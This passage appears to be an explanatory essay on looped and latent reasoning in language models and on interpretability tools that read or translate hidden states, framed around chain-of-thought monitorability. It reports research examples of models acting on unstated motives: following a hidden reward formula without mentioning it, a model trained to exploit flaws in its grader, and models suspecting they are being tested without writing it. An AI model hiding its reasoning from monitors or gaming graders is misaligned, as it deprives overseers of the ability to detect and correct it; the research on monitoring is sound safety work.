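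In *Loop大爆发！中国团队打响AI架构翻身仗* (November 2026), the Chinese news site Sina linked a second large model, Zhipu's GLM-5.4, to looped transformers. At least one deployed frontier model therefore probably loops its layers, but OpenAI has not confirmed that Astra does. These reports describe loops within the computation for each token, not a model that replaces its written reasoning with hidden states, as Coconut does.

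A model can also do more of its reasoning silently without any change in design. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Raschka doubts that looping caused Astra's shorter reasoning and suggests that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and needs to write out less. That could explain why the reasoning is shorter, but length alone doesn't explain why monitoring became harder, because short reasoning can still include everything that matters.

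### Why it matters that reasoning passes through words

A token from Huginn's vocabulary of 65,536 carries at most 16 bits. A hidden state of 5,280 numbers, at 16 bits each, can hold up to 84,480 bits, but no labels show what the numbers represent. Replacing a written step with a hidden one therefore lets the model pass on much more information, but in a form people can't read directly.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that developers should try to preserve readable reasoning. On sufficiently hard tasks, an ordinary transformer has to use written tokens as working memory, because the task requires more consecutive steps than the model's layers provide. Models often write down their reasoning on easier tasks too, even though they don't need to. People or other programs can then read it and catch some harmful plans before the model acts on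 them. Korbak and colleagues considered this opportunity fragile, partly because models that reason in hidden states would not need to write their reasoning down. They asked developers to measure how well their models' reasoning can be monitored and to consider this when choosing a design.

Written reasoning is often an incomplete account of how a model reached its answer. Hao and colleagues point to earlier studies in which models wrote down one line of reasoning and apparently used another. Written reasoning is still easy to test, since anyone can change a number in one step and see whether the answer changes. To test a hidden step the same way, one first has to find the number in the vector.

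Supporters of hidden reasoning think words are a poor medium for much reasoning. Hao and colleagues argue that most tokens in a written solution only make it fluent, while a few require difficult planning, yet the model uses about the same computation on each. Geiping and colleagues add that looping needs neither specially written solutions for training nor a long context to hold them. They also hope it can capture forms of reasoning that are hard to put into words, such as spatial reasoning.

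Another argument is that a written token commits the model to one path, whereas a hidden state could keep several open. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* describes a trade-off in which committing to a token risks an early mistake but allows precise computation. Writing a token replaces a noisy state with a vector from a fixed list, much like the clean-up step for Plate's holographic vectors. This may be one reason written reasoning still did better than Coconut on maths problems.

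### Attempts to read the hidden steps

The simplest way to read a hidden step is to treat it as if the model were about to write a token. Hao and colleagues multiplied Coconut's hidden states by the output matrix and looked at the most likely tokens. On maths problems, the first hidden step often gave possible intermediate results, such as 20 or 35 in a problem that requires 4 × 5 × 7. Although the training loss didn't require these values, they are present in a readable form. This result leaves open whether the later steps use them.

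Hao and colleagues also interrupted the hidden reasoning on ProsQA and made the model continue in words. In one problem, the first move from "Alex" could lead to any of four concepts. After one hidden step, the model gave the highest probability, 0.33, to "lempus". After two, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which follows a different first move. They concluded that the model keeps several paths open in its hidden state and searches them in parallel.

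That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A model that was uncertain but not searching would also spread its probability over several concepts. The models trained without hidden steps solved nearly as many of the problems, so the high score can't depend on a search carried out in those steps. A stronger test would remove one path from the hidden state and check whether that path drops out of the model's search.

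Geiping and colleagues plotted how each token's state in Huginn moved from loop to loop. Many states settled at a fixed point. Others, such as the state for "3" in a maths problem about a three-egg omelette, moved in orbits, and a few drifted steadily in one direction. The researchers suggested that the orbits might help with arithmetic and that the model might use the drifting states to count loops. These are guesses based on a few examples, and the researchers did not test them with an intervention like the one Maheswaranathan and Sussillo made on the sentiment networks.

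Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked inside Huginn for step-by-step reasoning like that in a written solution and found little evidence of it. They decoded its hidden states during arithmetic problems and tracked how highly the intermediate and final results ranked among the possible tokens. If Huginn reasoned step by step, the intermediate result should rise in rank before the final one. The decoded results depended heavily on the layer and the decoding method. Huginn might still compute intermediate results in a form that these methods miss, just as linear probes missed the tokens that small GRUs stored by magnitude.

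Looped models with different designs may also need different tools. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* separates models that only carry their state forward, such as Ouro, from those that reread the input at every loop, such as Huginn. It tracks eight models loop by loop using only their own outputs, without trained probes.

Models without loops have better linear tools for reading their hidden states. The Jacobian lens estimates how a small change to an intermediate state would affect the model's later output, averages these estimates over many positions, and uses the average to list the words that a state represents. In October 2026, Anthropic described a version that groups similar states, fits a separate matrix to each group, and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. It revealed intermediate results more reliably than the original, although Anthropic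 presented the work as preliminary. The final tool is still a single linear map for each layer.

### Translating hidden states into text

A list of words can show that a state involves "rabbit", but not whether the model is describing a rabbit or planning a rhyme. Some tools therefore use a second language model to turn a state into sentences. *LatentQA* trains a decoder to answer open-ended questions about a state. The training requires examples with known answers, and the wording of a question can influence the decoder's answer.

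Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided both problems by training a pair of models together. The verbalizer $V$ turns a hidden state $h$ into a text of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor $A$ sees only the text and tries to produce $h$ again. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - A(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

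The recursive autoencoders of Pollack and Socher turned words into a vector and back. This one turns a vector into words and back.

This loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true. The two models could develop a private code, and some early versions began producing garbled text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both models on ordinary summaries of the text that had produced each state. They later checked for a code by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

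The measure of success was the share of the variation in the states that the reconstructions captured, where 0 means always guessing the average state and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The summaries alone scored 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8. The text still leaves out 20% to 40% of the variation, and the model could depend on the missing part.

Because the reconstructor turns text into a state, people can edit a state by editing its description. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of the model's state at the end of that line, before it wrote the second, already mentioned "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, and "habit" to "house". They reconstructed states from the original and edited descriptions and added the difference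 to the model's real state. The edit worked about half the time. In one case, the model wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

A second edit gives better evidence because the changed word was not itself the desired output. The model was told to give a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers much more common, and had a larger effect than adding a random vector of the same kind. The description had therefore captured something that influenced the choice but was missing from the written answer.

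The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. General themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Further training didn't reduce the rate of false claims.

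People can check a claim about the input by reading the input, but they can't check a claim about the model's computation this way, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used other methods to confirm their main findings. In one case, a faulty tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 before calling the tool, and a separate analysis of which internal features influenced the answer supported this.

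The translator can also miss information that appears in the model's written text. In a safety test where the model sometimes wrote that the scenario seemed artificial, descriptions of 50 randomly chosen tokens revealed this less often than the written text did. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to such a statement gave no sign of it. What the translator reveals also depends on the layer it is trained on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Samuel Marks, a member of their team, and co-authors had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that graded its answers. A translator trained just before the middle layer revealed this motive, and automated investigators that used it could identify the cause of the model's behavior without seeing the training data. A translator trained two thirds of the way up mentioned some of the resulting habits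 but not the motive.

These tests used models that still reason in words, so researchers can compare a translation with the written reasoning. With Coconut's hidden steps, they could compare a translation only with the question and the answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for their themes rather than relying on individual claims. They plan to use the descriptions in future pre-release audits to check whether a model suspects it is being tested without writing this in its output. Lindsey says Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its main focus from fully explaining neural networks to research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The shift is partly due to concern that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect hidden states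 directly.
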